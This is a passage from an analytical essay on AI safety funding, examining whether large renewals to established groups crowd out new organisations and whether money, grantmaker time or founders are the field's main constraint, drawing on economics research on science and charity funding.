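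This is the clearest evidence that established grantees made it harder for newcomers to get funding. Money was available, but Cotra, the only person who could have approved it, was busy with renewals. Unknown founders were at a further disadvantage because she gave much of her remaining time to projects that somebody she knew had recommended.

Renewals are also tempting because they can move more money per hour of a grantmaker's time. Suppose a renewal takes 20 hours and moves $5 million, while a grant to a new group takes 60 hours and moves $500,000. The renewal moves $250,000 per hour and the new grant about $8,300. If hours are scarcer than money, the new group must do more than 30 times as much good per dollar to be the better use of an hour.

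But Cotra gave another reason, unrelated to renewing grants to established groups. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for helping someone start an organisation than for giving the same person a career grant or a place on a PhD programme because, in its experience, new organisations often brought complications, particularly when their founders were young and inexperienced.

Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, now has far more staff. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Even so, Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on what it can do, and it expects to keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. A small new group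 therefore no longer depends on one person's availability, but it still has to compete with very large grants for staff attention.

### How much money do the renewals take?

Kairos (2026), which recruits and trains people for AI safety work, announced that Coefficient had given it $50 million for two years. With Redwood's and Epoch's grants, that makes at least $188 million, under a fifth of the more than $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit this year. A few days before Coefficient published its figure for Redwood, Stan (2026) reported a lower one in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, $36 million, which may be one year of the same grant.

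New organisations also got very large sums. Coefficient's biggest AI safety grant ever was $160 million to Resolution, and it gave an initial $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians. Together, the two got $170 million, compared with about $138 million for Redwood and Epoch. Coefficient chose these examples to show how ambitious it had become, so they aren't a fair sample of its grants, but they do show that it funds new groups as well as enlarging ones it already supports.

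Resolution isn't a typical newcomer, though. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, is a well-known scientist who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Resolution also absorbed Timaeus, which already had its own funders. Its $160 million in backing is therefore weak evidence about our researcher's chances.

Still, Coefficient probably wouldn't have given her the money if it had turned Redwood down. It is short of staff and already hopes to keep increasing its giving if it finds enough good projects. In 2026, at least, the money spent on renewals seems to be a smaller obstacle to her than the staff time they take.

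That could change quickly if budgets fell. Suppose a funder gives away $100 million a year and has promised $60 million of it to existing grantees. If its budget drops by 30% to $70 million and it keeps its promises, the money for newcomers falls by 75%, from $40 million to $10 million. Many donors' fortunes depend on the leading AI companies. Chen asked people who know the field how likely those companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One quoted an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything. Epoch's three-year grant will still be running at the end of those two years.

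### Competing for staff

Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger budgets, including higher salaries "to compete for top talent". Kairos is offering $140,000 to $195,000 for senior roles, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. BlueDot's largest seed grant is $200,000 to cover six to 12 months, so a new group could spend all of it on one person and still not match Kairos's offer.

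Kairos had three employees in January 2026, has 12 now and wants 18 by the end of the year. It is looking for many generalists who can run projects and organisations, and in April it called the lack of them the field's biggest talent gap. These people might otherwise start something of their own or become a founder's first employee.

Higher pay can also bring in people from outside the field. An experienced manager at a technology company might take a job at Kairos but would never have joined a three-person charity, so the charity hasn't lost anyone. Whether Kairos takes staff from newcomers therefore depends on where its recruits would otherwise have worked, which a salary range doesn't show.

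In 2023, Hobbhahn considered the opposite worry, that new groups would keep good people away from the AI companies' safety teams. He answered that the companies had so much more money, prestige and computing power that they could hire anyone they really wanted. His answer gives no reassurance about small groups, which now also have to compete with well-paid nonprofits.

Beginners are much easier to find. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its research training programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept more than 500 people. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones grew too. A new group that can train its own staff has plenty of candidates, though a founder with a six-month grant may not have time to train them.

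### When a subject looks taken

Donors who care about existential risk often look for subjects that few other people are working on. This is usually sensible, but it can lead a grantmaker to treat a subject as covered once one respectable group has started on it. Epoch, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity and adding programmes on the economics of AI, so someone who now proposes a small institute on that subject will have to explain why Epoch isn't enough.

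A newcomer can be useful by checking an established group's results, trying a method that group has rejected, or continuing the work if that group fails. But a busy grantmaker may see only duplication, and some founders will expect this and never apply. Those founders don't appear in any list of rejections, which makes this effect the hardest of the four to measure.

Funders can also spread crowding out by copying each other. Linchuan Zhang, then a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought in 2023 that most other institutions funding this work lacked either the technical knowledge or the nerve to back projects that Open Philanthropy had passed over. In Zhang's view, they saved their money, followed Open Philanthropy's lead, or made choices that looked obviously safe. A newcomer could therefore lose several grants because one grantmaker thought its subject was already covered.

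In a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argued that funders in a hurry tend to rely on reputation, asking whether people they trust can vouch for an applicant when they should ask whether the applicant's work is good. The critic said these funders then miss capable people in places such as Lagos or Jakarta who have no link to the usual institutions. The essay has no grant data to support this, but Cotra's account of her referrals fits it well.

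Some newer arrangements give established groups more say in grantmaking. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) set up a nine-member advisory panel and asked it for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely effects were in dispute. Manifund names four of the members: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but CHAI were on SFF's 2025 list of grantees. The panel can't approve or veto grants, and there is no sign that its members have opposed a rival. But a newcomer whose work is controversial may now have to satisfy organisations that compete for the same money.

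Lightcone Commons lets evaluators recommend any organisation in the world, even one that hasn't applied. This should help founders who are bad at paperwork, but only if an evaluator has heard of them.

### Training, incubators and hosting

Many newcomers learned the work at an established group. Redwood grew quickly but had decided to shrink again by 2023, and Hobbhahn suspected this had made funders more cautious. He still considered Redwood mostly a success because, even on the least generous reading, it had produced a lot of talented researchers. Kairos has identified about 80 people who went from its programmes into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, though it can't be sure how many would have got those jobs without the programmes. A person who takes a job at a large group hasn't become a founder, but new groups need trained employees too.

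Incubators help founders more directly. Halcyon Futures reports 30 new organisations and companies launched and $500 million in follow-on funding. BlueDot runs a five-day incubator in San Francisco that offers up to $200,000 to founders it decides to back, and its first 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from other sources. These programmes and Project Tailwind offer much of what Hobbhahn wanted from his starter package.

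Kairos plans to open an incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027. It thinks existing incubators leave a large gap in support for non-technical projects, and it wants to help founders who already know the field well. An outsider may therefore get little from it. Kairos is also setting up a team with a large budget to carry out short, urgent projects itself. Some of those projects would otherwise have no one to run them, but others might have given a newcomer a first chance to run a project.

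Established groups can also vouch for people more widely. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database in which organisations share information about people who took part in their programmes or applied for jobs. People can see their own profiles, add to them or opt out. If one organisation has to reject a good candidate, another could find them through the database. It will do less for people who have never got into a participating organisation's programme or applied for a job there.

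Hosting, or fiscal sponsorship, is the help most visible in public grant lists. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, roughly a third of the 88 grants, with about a third of the money, went through another charity. Lightcone Infrastructure received $1.3 million for itself and $1.2 million for four projects it hosted. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, received $194,000 for its own teams and $897,000 for two groups it hosted.

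The ILINA Program, a Nairobi-based group that supports African researchers, got $369,000 this way, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. ILINA's founder, Cecil Abungu, had already studied for a PhD at Cambridge with some funding from Coefficient, the field's largest funder. His case shows that money can reach people outside the usual cities, but it does little to answer the complaint about reputations, because he already had a famous university and Coefficient's support behind him.

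### How much goes to newcomers?

BlueDot had made 1,276 rapid and career grants by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them that year. They totalled $9.15 million, about an eighth of what Redwood alone will receive. Someone counting grants would conclude that newcomers get almost everything, but might conclude the opposite from the dollar totals. A useful comparison needs both figures and must identify which recipients are new.

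SFF's lists don't mark first-time recipients, and grant size is a poor way to identify newcomers. In 2025, the eight grants of $1 million or more made up 33% of the money, while the 21 grants of $100,000 or less made up 4%. But the two largest grants went to young groups. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop and was founded in 2024, got $2.0 million, and the AI Policy Institute, founded in 2023, got $1.6 million. Some of the smallest grants went to much older organisations, such as the Millennium Project, which dates from the 1990s and got $15,950.

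SFF's rules that year may have favoured groups with other supporters. Its software boosted applicants who took some of their funding as a matching pledge, because a match brings in outside money. A founder who knows no other donors can't do much with such a pledge. The eight largest grants included about half of the $8.83 million still waiting to be matched, compared with 2% for the 21 smallest.

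According to Manifund, SFF recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations in its 2026 round. There were only 88 grants in 2025, so as a rough lower bound, 26 of the 114 organisations (23%) had no SFF grant that year. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the 2025 grantees will not have returned. But a group with no grant in 2025 could have had one in 2023, or could be 20 years old, and this method doesn't show how much money these groups got. Between the two rounds, the average grant grew by 41% and the number of grants by 31%, so SFF used more of its extra money to increase the size of grants than to increase their number.

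A proper count would check every name against all of SFF's earlier lists and then look up when each group began. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted that year's recipients by subject after a brief look at their websites, and someone could find many founding dates the same way. But names can mislead, because a renamed group would look new and a new team inside an old charity would look old. Whoever does the count would have to decide whether SecureDNA, whose $1.5 million goes through SecureBio, is a separate organisation.

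A bigger problem is that Coefficient's public list omits some of its largest grants. By November, the list showed 75 grants worth $240.6 million for 2026 from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, but left out the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute. Those three grants come to at least $240 million, about as much as everything on the list, and $170 million of that went to new organisations. If new organisations received 10% of the listed money, adding the three missing grants would raise their share to about 40%. Until Coefficient publishes its largest grants alongside the others, a percentage calculated from the list would be close to meaningless.

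### What would newcomers have received otherwise?

Even a perfect count wouldn't prove crowding out. Established groups may get most of the money because they have the best projects, or because few newcomers have applied. The table shows two invented funds, each with $100 million to give.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Established groups receive | $80m | $50m |
| Newcomers receive | $20m | $50m |
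| Newcomers would receive if the established groups didn't exist | $22m | $75m |
| Loss to newcomers | $2m | $25m |

Funding established groups leaves $2 million less for newcomers at Fund A and $25 million less at Fund B, even though Fund A looks worse for newcomers. Fund B divides its money evenly between established groups and newcomers. Fund A has found few new projects worth supporting, and it would leave most of its money unspent if there were no established groups to fund.

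The third row is the one that matters, but grant lists don't include it. Researchers have tried to estimate similar figures for science and charity funding, but in AI safety the best evidence so far comes from what grantmakers say they would do with more money. One example is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of what its evaluators would have funded next in 2025. If most of that additional money would have gone to groups that got nothing, a tight budget was keeping them out, whereas newcomers were further from being funded if most of it would have gone to groups that already had a grant. The list covers only projects the evaluators knew about.

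Zhang answered the same question for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023. He guessed that even if the fund roughly doubled what it raised, it would prioritise independent researchers and its existing grantees over most new organisations. That would have helped our researcher while she was working alone, but counted against her once she wanted to hire two people. His guess also suggests that the cost of renewals wasn't the only thing keeping new organisations out, since most would still have been a lower priority with about twice the money.

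The fund has since closed, and several programmes now exist specifically for new organisations, so Zhang's answer is mainly of historical interest. Coefficient could give a more useful answer by explaining what it would have done with Redwood's $70 million, and the staff time it spent on the grant, if Redwood hadn't asked.

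## What does research on science and charity funding show about crowding out?

We can't observe who would get Redwood's $70 million in 2026 if Redwood didn't exist. But in science and charity, researchers have found events that come close to an experiment, such as a leading scientist dying early, an applicant missing a grant by one place in the ranking, or an earthquake setting off a national fundraising appeal.

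The studies below bear on two of the four ways an established group might hurt a newcomer: competing for funding and making a subject look already covered. They don't measure competition for staff or for grantmakers' time, which may matter more in AI safety now.

### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. For each paper these scientists had led in their last five years, the economists used a US National Library of Medicine tool to collect articles on closely related subjects, and treated each collection as a small subfield. They then compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 built around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

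After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, fell by about 23% for awards linked to the co-authors' articles and rose by about 12% for awards linked to other people's. Most of the extra articles came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's old rivals.

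Prominent scientists therefore seem to keep outsiders away, but rarely by blocking their grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only three edited journals. The increase in work by outsiders was about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and 4% in the others. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. If so, the outsiders decided that the subject was taken before any grantmaker could make that judgment.

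The star's co-authors may have had more direct control through grant panels. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders' articles rose by 14% where few of the star's co-authors had recently served on these panels. Outsiders' articles fell by 7.5% where more of them had, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. This correlation could have other causes, but it is a reason to watch arrangements such as SFF's advisory panel, which includes some of its grantees.

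The main result would carry over only if an AI safety organisation discouraged outsiders the way one famous biologist did. Redwood may well do this in its own subject. But the average biology subfield already had about 76 related articles when its star died, nearly 90% of them by people who had never worked with the star. An AI safety subject may have only one sizable team, and if it closed, its former staff might be the only people able to continue the work. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results outside the life sciences, and say that gatekeeping might help a field early on by letting people build on shared methods.

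### Just above and just below the line

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied how one early grant affects the next. The Matthew effect is the tendency of success to bring more success. In the Netherlands, recent PhDs compete for a €250,000 grant, and everyone whose review score is above a fixed line gets one. People just above and just below the line have almost the same scores, so any large difference in their later careers probably comes from the grant.

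| | Just won | Just missed |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Four years after the first competition, the narrow winners had raised about €40,000 more than those who narrowly missed, excluding the first grant. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and the winners had raised more than twice as much.

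Part of the gap arose because many people who missed the first grant never applied for the mid-career one. Among those who did, 25% won, compared with 44% of the earlier winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won, up from 10%. That would have closed roughly 30% of the gap, or about half of it if the extra applicants had done as well as the winners. The rest of the gap could have arisen because reviewers were impressed by the first grant, or because winners had more time to write a good proposal.

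Evidence from other countries points to a smaller effect. In records of 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain, 26% of people who won an early grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15% of those whose early applications failed. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the 11-point gap therefore reflects differences between the applicants. As in the Dutch study, previous winners were more likely to apply for later grants, but reviewers did not clearly score them higher. These funders had no strict cut-off, so the comparison is less reliable than the Dutch one. It also leaves out later grants from other funders.

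The Dutch system resembles AI safety in one important way, since a single programme is the main source of money for young scientists. But AI safety has fewer fixed competitions and its budgets are growing fast, so a researcher who narrowly misses one grant this month might get another next month, which would weaken the effect. If the budgets stopped growing, her position would be closer to that of the Dutch applicants.

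A rejected applicant also needs to know that it is worth trying again. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which takes a funder almost no effort. The Canadian health research agency also offers bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it has turned down, and the Matthew effect was less evident there. Macroscopic and Project Tailwind don't answer everyone, so an applicant who came very close could easily conclude that she had no chance.

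### Can a first grant bring in more money?

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, applied a similar method to small American energy companies. The US Department of Energy ranks applicants for research grants, so Howell could compare firms just above and just below the cut-off. A first-phase grant provides $150,000 for early testing, and winners can then apply for about $1 million. According to a later report for the Department of Energy (2019), the rankings run from 1995 to 2013 and cover two programmes, one for energy efficiency and renewables and the other for fossil fuels.

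In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, Howell (2014) found that a first-phase grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The grant also increased revenue and the firm's chance of survival. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell concluded that first-phase grants did not, on average, crowd out private capital.

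An older study, by Wallsten in 2000, found that grants from the same federal scheme did crowd out firms' own research spending. Howell describes the study, which covered 367 firms that won grants and 90 that applied and failed, in slides prepared for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Howell's evidence is more convincing on the effect of winning, because firms on either side of a cut-off are more alike than winners and losers in general. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and a firm could spend less of its own money on research and still become more attractive to investors.

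Howell found that the grants helped most where firms were short of cash, and thinks investors probably weren't simply treating the grant as a seal of approval. This is encouraging for a researcher with an untested idea and no savings. The finding fits AI safety less well, because grantmakers there tend to ask who can vouch for an applicant, so a funder's approval may help as much as the money.

Howell's result depends on investors who want a share in a promising company before someone else gets one. Donors, who face the giver's dilemma, have no such reason to hurry. In AI safety, the same funder may also pay for both the first and second grants, as when a BlueDot grantee later gets a grant from Coefficient, which funds BlueDot. The comparison also covers only the firms on either side of the award cutoff. If a winner's investors would otherwise have backed another energy company, that company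 lost funding, and Howell's figures don't measure that loss.

AI safety funders could copy the method. Manifund now reports how much its grantees went on to raise, but to measure the effect of its grants it would have to compare that with how much the applicants it almost funded raised. A small programme couldn't learn much this way. Grantmaking.ai's open round made 33 grants, and an effect as large as Howell's would mean about three more groups raising money later, which could easily happen by chance. BlueDot has made more than 1,300 rapid grants, which is enough for this comparison if it kept its reviewers' scores.

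### What happens to other donors' money

When the government gives a charity money, private donations to that charity may fall. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), Andreoni and Payne asked whether donors cut back because they saw the grant or because the charity stopped asking for donations. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002, most of which provided social services.

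Andreoni and Payne looked only at changes in grants that they could predict from how long a state's members of Congress had served, because length of service shouldn't affect donations directly. Simply comparing grants with donations would mislead, since an event like a hurricane brings in both. The table gives their main estimates for an extra $1,000 of government money.

| Effect of an extra $1,000 grant | Amount |
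|---|---|
| Change in the charity's fundraising spending | −$141 |
| Donations lost because it asked less | −$798 |
| Change in giving by donors themselves | +$41 |
| Total change in donations | −$757 |
| Extra money the charity has for its work | +$384 |

The last row is the grant minus the lost donations, plus the $141 the charity saved. On these figures, donors hardly reacted to the grant. The charities lost donations because they asked for less, although another dollar spent on fundraising would have raised more than five dollars.

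The $757 estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range from about $180 to $1,340. Leaving out charities concerned with crime lowers the estimate to $548, and adding environmental charities raises it to $1,262. An earlier draft, *Crowding out Both Sides of the Philanthropy Market* (Andreoni and Payne, 2008), used fewer than half as many charities and put the loss at about $560. Many other studies have found little or no crowding out. The prediction from Congress is also odd, because charities in states with longer-serving Democrats received less grant money. The finding that reduced fundraising explains most of the loss is more consistent, with a share of 72% or more in every version tested.

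In AI safety, a founder who has just received a large grant from Coefficient would also be tempted to stop writing applications. Andreoni and Payne think most donors didn't know when a charity's grants changed, but AI safety grantmakers often do know, and some reduce their own grants by the amount others give. Direct crowding out is therefore likely to be larger in this field. A group that refuses to take more than half its income from one funder has to keep fundraising, which should limit the crowding out that comes from reduced fundraising.

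If a big group stops asking other donors for money, those donors may have more left for small groups, so newcomers don't necessarily lose. A fall in donations to one charity doesn't show where the money went, so a study of newcomers has to track where the donors give instead.

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) examines how disaster appeals affected giving by 107,559 British donors who gave through accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation. The accounts recorded the exact dates of 4.5 million gifts to more than 80,000 charities. Between 2009 and 2014, the Disasters Emergency Committee, a group of 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals after disasters and humanitarian crises overseas. The economists compared giving in the 20 weeks after each appeal with giving at other times.

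Donations to the aid charities jumped. Donations to all other charities also rose in the first five weeks, then fell below normal for several weeks before recovering. Over the full 20 weeks, the other charities received about as much as usual, so the appeals raised total giving. The published version, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022), describes the same pattern.

These donors were unusually generous, giving an average of £1,478 a year, and just over half were in the top tenth of British donors. The accounts leave out any gifts they made in cash or from an ordinary bank account. A total for all other charities could also hide losses at a few small ones that do similar work to the 13.

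The result would carry over to funders who can give more when they see more good projects, as Coefficient currently can, but much less well to a fund with a fixed annual budget. Timing also matters. An established charity can get through a few weeks of low donations, but a researcher whose money runs out in those weeks can't make up for it with higher funding from earlier ones.

### Did the work get better?

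In biology, outsiders apparently did better work in a subfield after a star scientist there died. They published about 38% more articles that ended up among the most cited 1% for their year, with no increase in the least cited quarter. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

However, Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers didn't write more articles in total. Their extra work in these subfields replaced work they would have done in others. An engineer who leaves a commercial AI job to work on safety takes no work away from other safety subjects, so new entrants could add more to AI safety than the newcomers added to biology. Someone who moves from one safety team to another is more like the biologists.

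Narrow winners and narrow losers of the Dutch grants went on to have similar numbers of publications and citations, even though the winners got more money and more professorships. By contrast, a first-phase grant raised the patents of Howell's energy firms, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by at least 30%, according to the National Academies. One possible reason for the difference is that a young academic who misses a grant often still has a salary and a laboratory, while a start-up without cash may have to drop the idea. An independent AI safety researcher's position is probably closer to the start-up's.

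The larger second grants Howell studied, of about $1 million, had almost no measurable effect beyond a small increase in cited patents. This is weak evidence that AI safety funders should make many first grants and few renewals, because the applicants for second grants differ between the two fields. Almost 40% of the first-phase winners never applied for the second phase, and Howell found signs that the weaker firms were the ones that did. Good energy companies can go to private investors instead, but Redwood and most other AI safety nonprofits can't, so the groups asking for renewals include the best ones.

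## What is in shortest supply: money, grantmakers or founders?

Extra money helped the energy companies in Howell's study because the companies already existed and officials had already ranked them. AI safety funders may have money but lack founders who want it or grantmakers with time to read proposals.

The limiting factor is the resource that would add the most good work if the field had one more unit of it and nothing else changed. The table shows three hypothetical fields in which every new project needs a founder, 100 hours of a grantmaker's time and $200,000.

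| Money | Grantmakers' hours | Founders | Projects started | What an eleventh project needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | Another $200,000 |
| $6m | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | Another 100 hours |
| $6m | 2,000 | 10 | 10 | Another founder |

Another $10 million would add ten projects in the first field and none in the other two. Project counts alone don't show this difference, because all three fields start ten projects.

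Funders can also use grantmakers' time or money to find more founders. In the third field, ten projects take up only half of the grantmakers' hours. If finding a new founder takes 200 hours of searching, each extra project takes 300 hours in total, and the field can add three. Or funders could give $25,000 each to people who are thinking about founding something. If each small grant takes five hours to judge and one in ten leads to an organisation, each extra project takes 150 hours and costs $450,000, and the field can add six. If only one small grant in 50 works, the field can add just two, so searching is better.

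Much of the current disagreement about what is scarce comes down to these rates, which nobody has measured.

### From too much money to too little

Before 2022, people in effective altruism, the movement that produced many of these funders, often worried that they had more money than good ways to spend it. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, seemed to have billions more to give. In February 2022 he and his colleagues opened the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. It gave budgets to around 100 regrantors and had committed about $130 million by the end of June.

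FTX collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned, and some grantees never received money it had promised them. Funding for the field fell back to roughly its old level, but the field now had many more people, including some who had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations, so the bar for funding rose.

In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had more good applications than it had money to fund, while Open Philanthropy had money but too little staff time to give it away.

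Money still seemed short in late 2024. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* lists gaps that Todd had seen as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round, but it gave more than $19 million and still couldn't fill every gap. For example, it gave $250,000 to SecureBio, a biosecurity group that Todd would have been happy to see get $1 million. The shortage was worst for groups that Good Ventures wouldn't fund, and Todd estimated that their funding bar was 1.5 to 3 times as high. He also thought Open Philanthropy was so short of staff that it could easily miss new groups that needed less than $250,000.

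He expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. According to Manifund, giving to AI safety more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, to about $1.85 billion.

### The case for grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in May 2026, argued that much of the available money was unspent for lack of grantmakers to direct it. He expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient routinely hired fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

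Grantmakers are short of time partly because they no longer just choose among applications. Coefficient wants dozens of projects for which it has no good proposals, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors. Its staff therefore do active grantmaking, deciding what should exist and recruiting someone to build it. This takes far more hours per dollar than renewing a grant, and Coefficient closed an open call for AI governance proposals to free up time for it.

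Muehlhauser accepts that founders are scarce too, but thinks grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time searching. Much of Coefficient's success in starting large new organisations has come from finding people outside its own circle. If that continues to work, founders are scarce because grantmakers have too little time to look for them.

The best evidence for this position comes from Coefficient's technical safety team, which roughly tripled its staff in a year. Its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and the team thought the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If it had already been funding nearly everything worthwhile in 2024, the extra grants should have been worse. This is close to the test in the definition, although the supply of money and founders also changed that year, and the team was judging its own grants.

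One reader doubted that grantmakers could be the constraint, because there seemed to be about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten staff, that is only about three organisations per grantmaker. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the more useful number was how many people could work in the field if someone funded them. The reply is fair because Muehlhauser's argument is about projects that don't exist yet, but nobody can count those projects, which makes the argument harder to check.

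A second objection, which seems stronger to me, is that the test holds everything else fixed, but a person who becomes a grantmaker might otherwise have founded something. If money is plentiful and capable people are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves. So Muehlhauser needs recruits who would find or help several founders but wouldn't have been exceptional founders themselves.

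Coefficient Giving could also get more from its existing staff by investigating each grant less thoroughly. It reported in September that it had already shortened its investigations and cut out steps, especially for grants clearly above its bar.

### The case for founders

EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, thinks organisations are in shortest supply. Money can do little until someone uses it to hire people and run a project. The field has plenty of courses and fellowships for individuals, but much less support for starting organisations where those individuals could work.

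EA Funds thinks the number of founders depends on how hard it is to try starting an organisation. Consider a researcher choosing between a safe job and months of fundraising that may fail. If she can get $25,000 quickly, she can run a small test before she decides. Some people who would otherwise have chosen a job or a PhD will then become founders. More grantmakers at a large funder wouldn't help this researcher much if none of them makes grants that small.

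The fund's open applications may also bring in ideas that a search for founders would miss, because a grantmaker who starts with a list of missing organisations looks for people to build them.

Low social status may also put founders off. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd argued that the field admires researchers and prolific writers more than people who build organisations, and that this drives would-be founders away. He acknowledged that he had founded an AI safety organisation himself and had less evidence than he would have liked. He also accepted that many great founders succeed without help, but replied that the start-up incubator Y Combinator has still produced some great companies.

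One person who replied agreed that many more people should found organisations but called the arguments weak. The most prominent founders in AI safety, this person noted, are arguably those who started OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps DeepMind. Many people in the field think that at least one of those companies has made the world more dangerous. A founder can do far more harm than an employee, so an extra founder isn't always a gain. Making it cheaper to start an organisation will also bring in some people whom funders should turn away.

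EA Funds is counting on a few very successful grants, so it could be right about founders even if none of its grants has a major success for years. If each grant has a 1% chance of producing an important organisation, a fund that makes 50 grants has a 61% chance of producing none.

### Noticing what others have missed

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed, doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He cares more about whether people in AI safety can notice important considerations that others underrate and act on them decisively.

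Spotting neglected dangers could matter more than adding grantmaker hours. Suppose a field funds ten projects. Nine are worth one point each, and the tenth, on a danger almost everyone has overlooked, is worth 20. Doubling the number of grantmakers might add nine more one-point projects, while one person who spots a second neglected danger would add more than twice as much. New grantmakers who learned the field from the same people and essays as current grantmakers will probably overlook the same dangers.

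There is some evidence that grantmakers have similar backgrounds. In 2025, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, looked up the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders. He found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He also found that the teams had about four people with academic-style backgrounds for every political advocate, and thought this helped explain why funders supported so much research and so little advocacy. He had disagreements with funders, and the teams have grown since, but hiring more people like the current members wouldn't remove this kind of bias.

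But noticing promising projects also takes time. A grantmaker who recently left Coefficient found that spending even a week on a subject nobody there had examined properly could reveal exciting projects, but staff rarely had a week to spare. On this account, Parikh and Muehlhauser want much the same thing but disagree about who is likely to provide it. Muehlhauser would hire more full-time grantmakers, some of them to work on strategy, while Parikh would rely more on part-time grantmakers, as his old fund did.

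All three arguments also suit the people making them. Muehlhauser was recruiting grantmakers, EA Funds was raising money for new organisations, and Parikh was explaining why he had decided to do less grantmaking.

### Telling the answers apart

Funders could settle part of this dispute with records they already keep. The table shows what one would expect to see if only one of money, grantmakers or founders were in short supply.

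| Record | Money is short | Grantmakers are short | Founders are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget at the end of the year | Spent | Unspent | Unspent |
| Good proposals | Refused for lack of money | Waiting, or refused unread | Nearly all funded |
| A new grantmaker's first grants | Replace colleagues' grants | As good as colleagues' grants | Few, or worse than colleagues' grants |

Coefficient clearly isn't short of money, since it expects to commit almost three times as much this year as last. The smaller Transformative AI Fund, by contrast, thinks it could spend several times the $0.9 million it opened with. Grantmaking.ai's open round gave away all of its $1 million and funded 6% of its applicants. The low acceptance rate doesn't prove that money was short, because many of the other 548 proposals may have been poor. The round's organisers would need to say how many of them they would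 have funded with another $1 million.

Coefficient, the largest funder, may have more money than it can place while programmes that make first grants run out of funds. It could end that shortage with a single grant, as it did when it paid for BlueDot's career programme.

The queues at Coefficient point to a shortage of grantmakers. The same former employee regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the bar get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. One reason Muehlhauser gave for good organisations still lacking money was likewise that Coefficient hadn't yet reviewed some of them. Scott Alexander, a writer who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF, objected that he could name five groups ready to use another $10 million each.

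Failed hiring rounds are harder to interpret. An angry applicant on the same forum doubted that Coefficient received fewer than ten qualified candidates for each job, and suspected that it was too choosy. Muehlhauser said his team often hired people straight from university, and that they were soon directing large sums. But each beginner needs a manager, and Coefficient has a limited number of experienced ones. If management capacity is the obstacle, even thousands more applications from graduates won't help.

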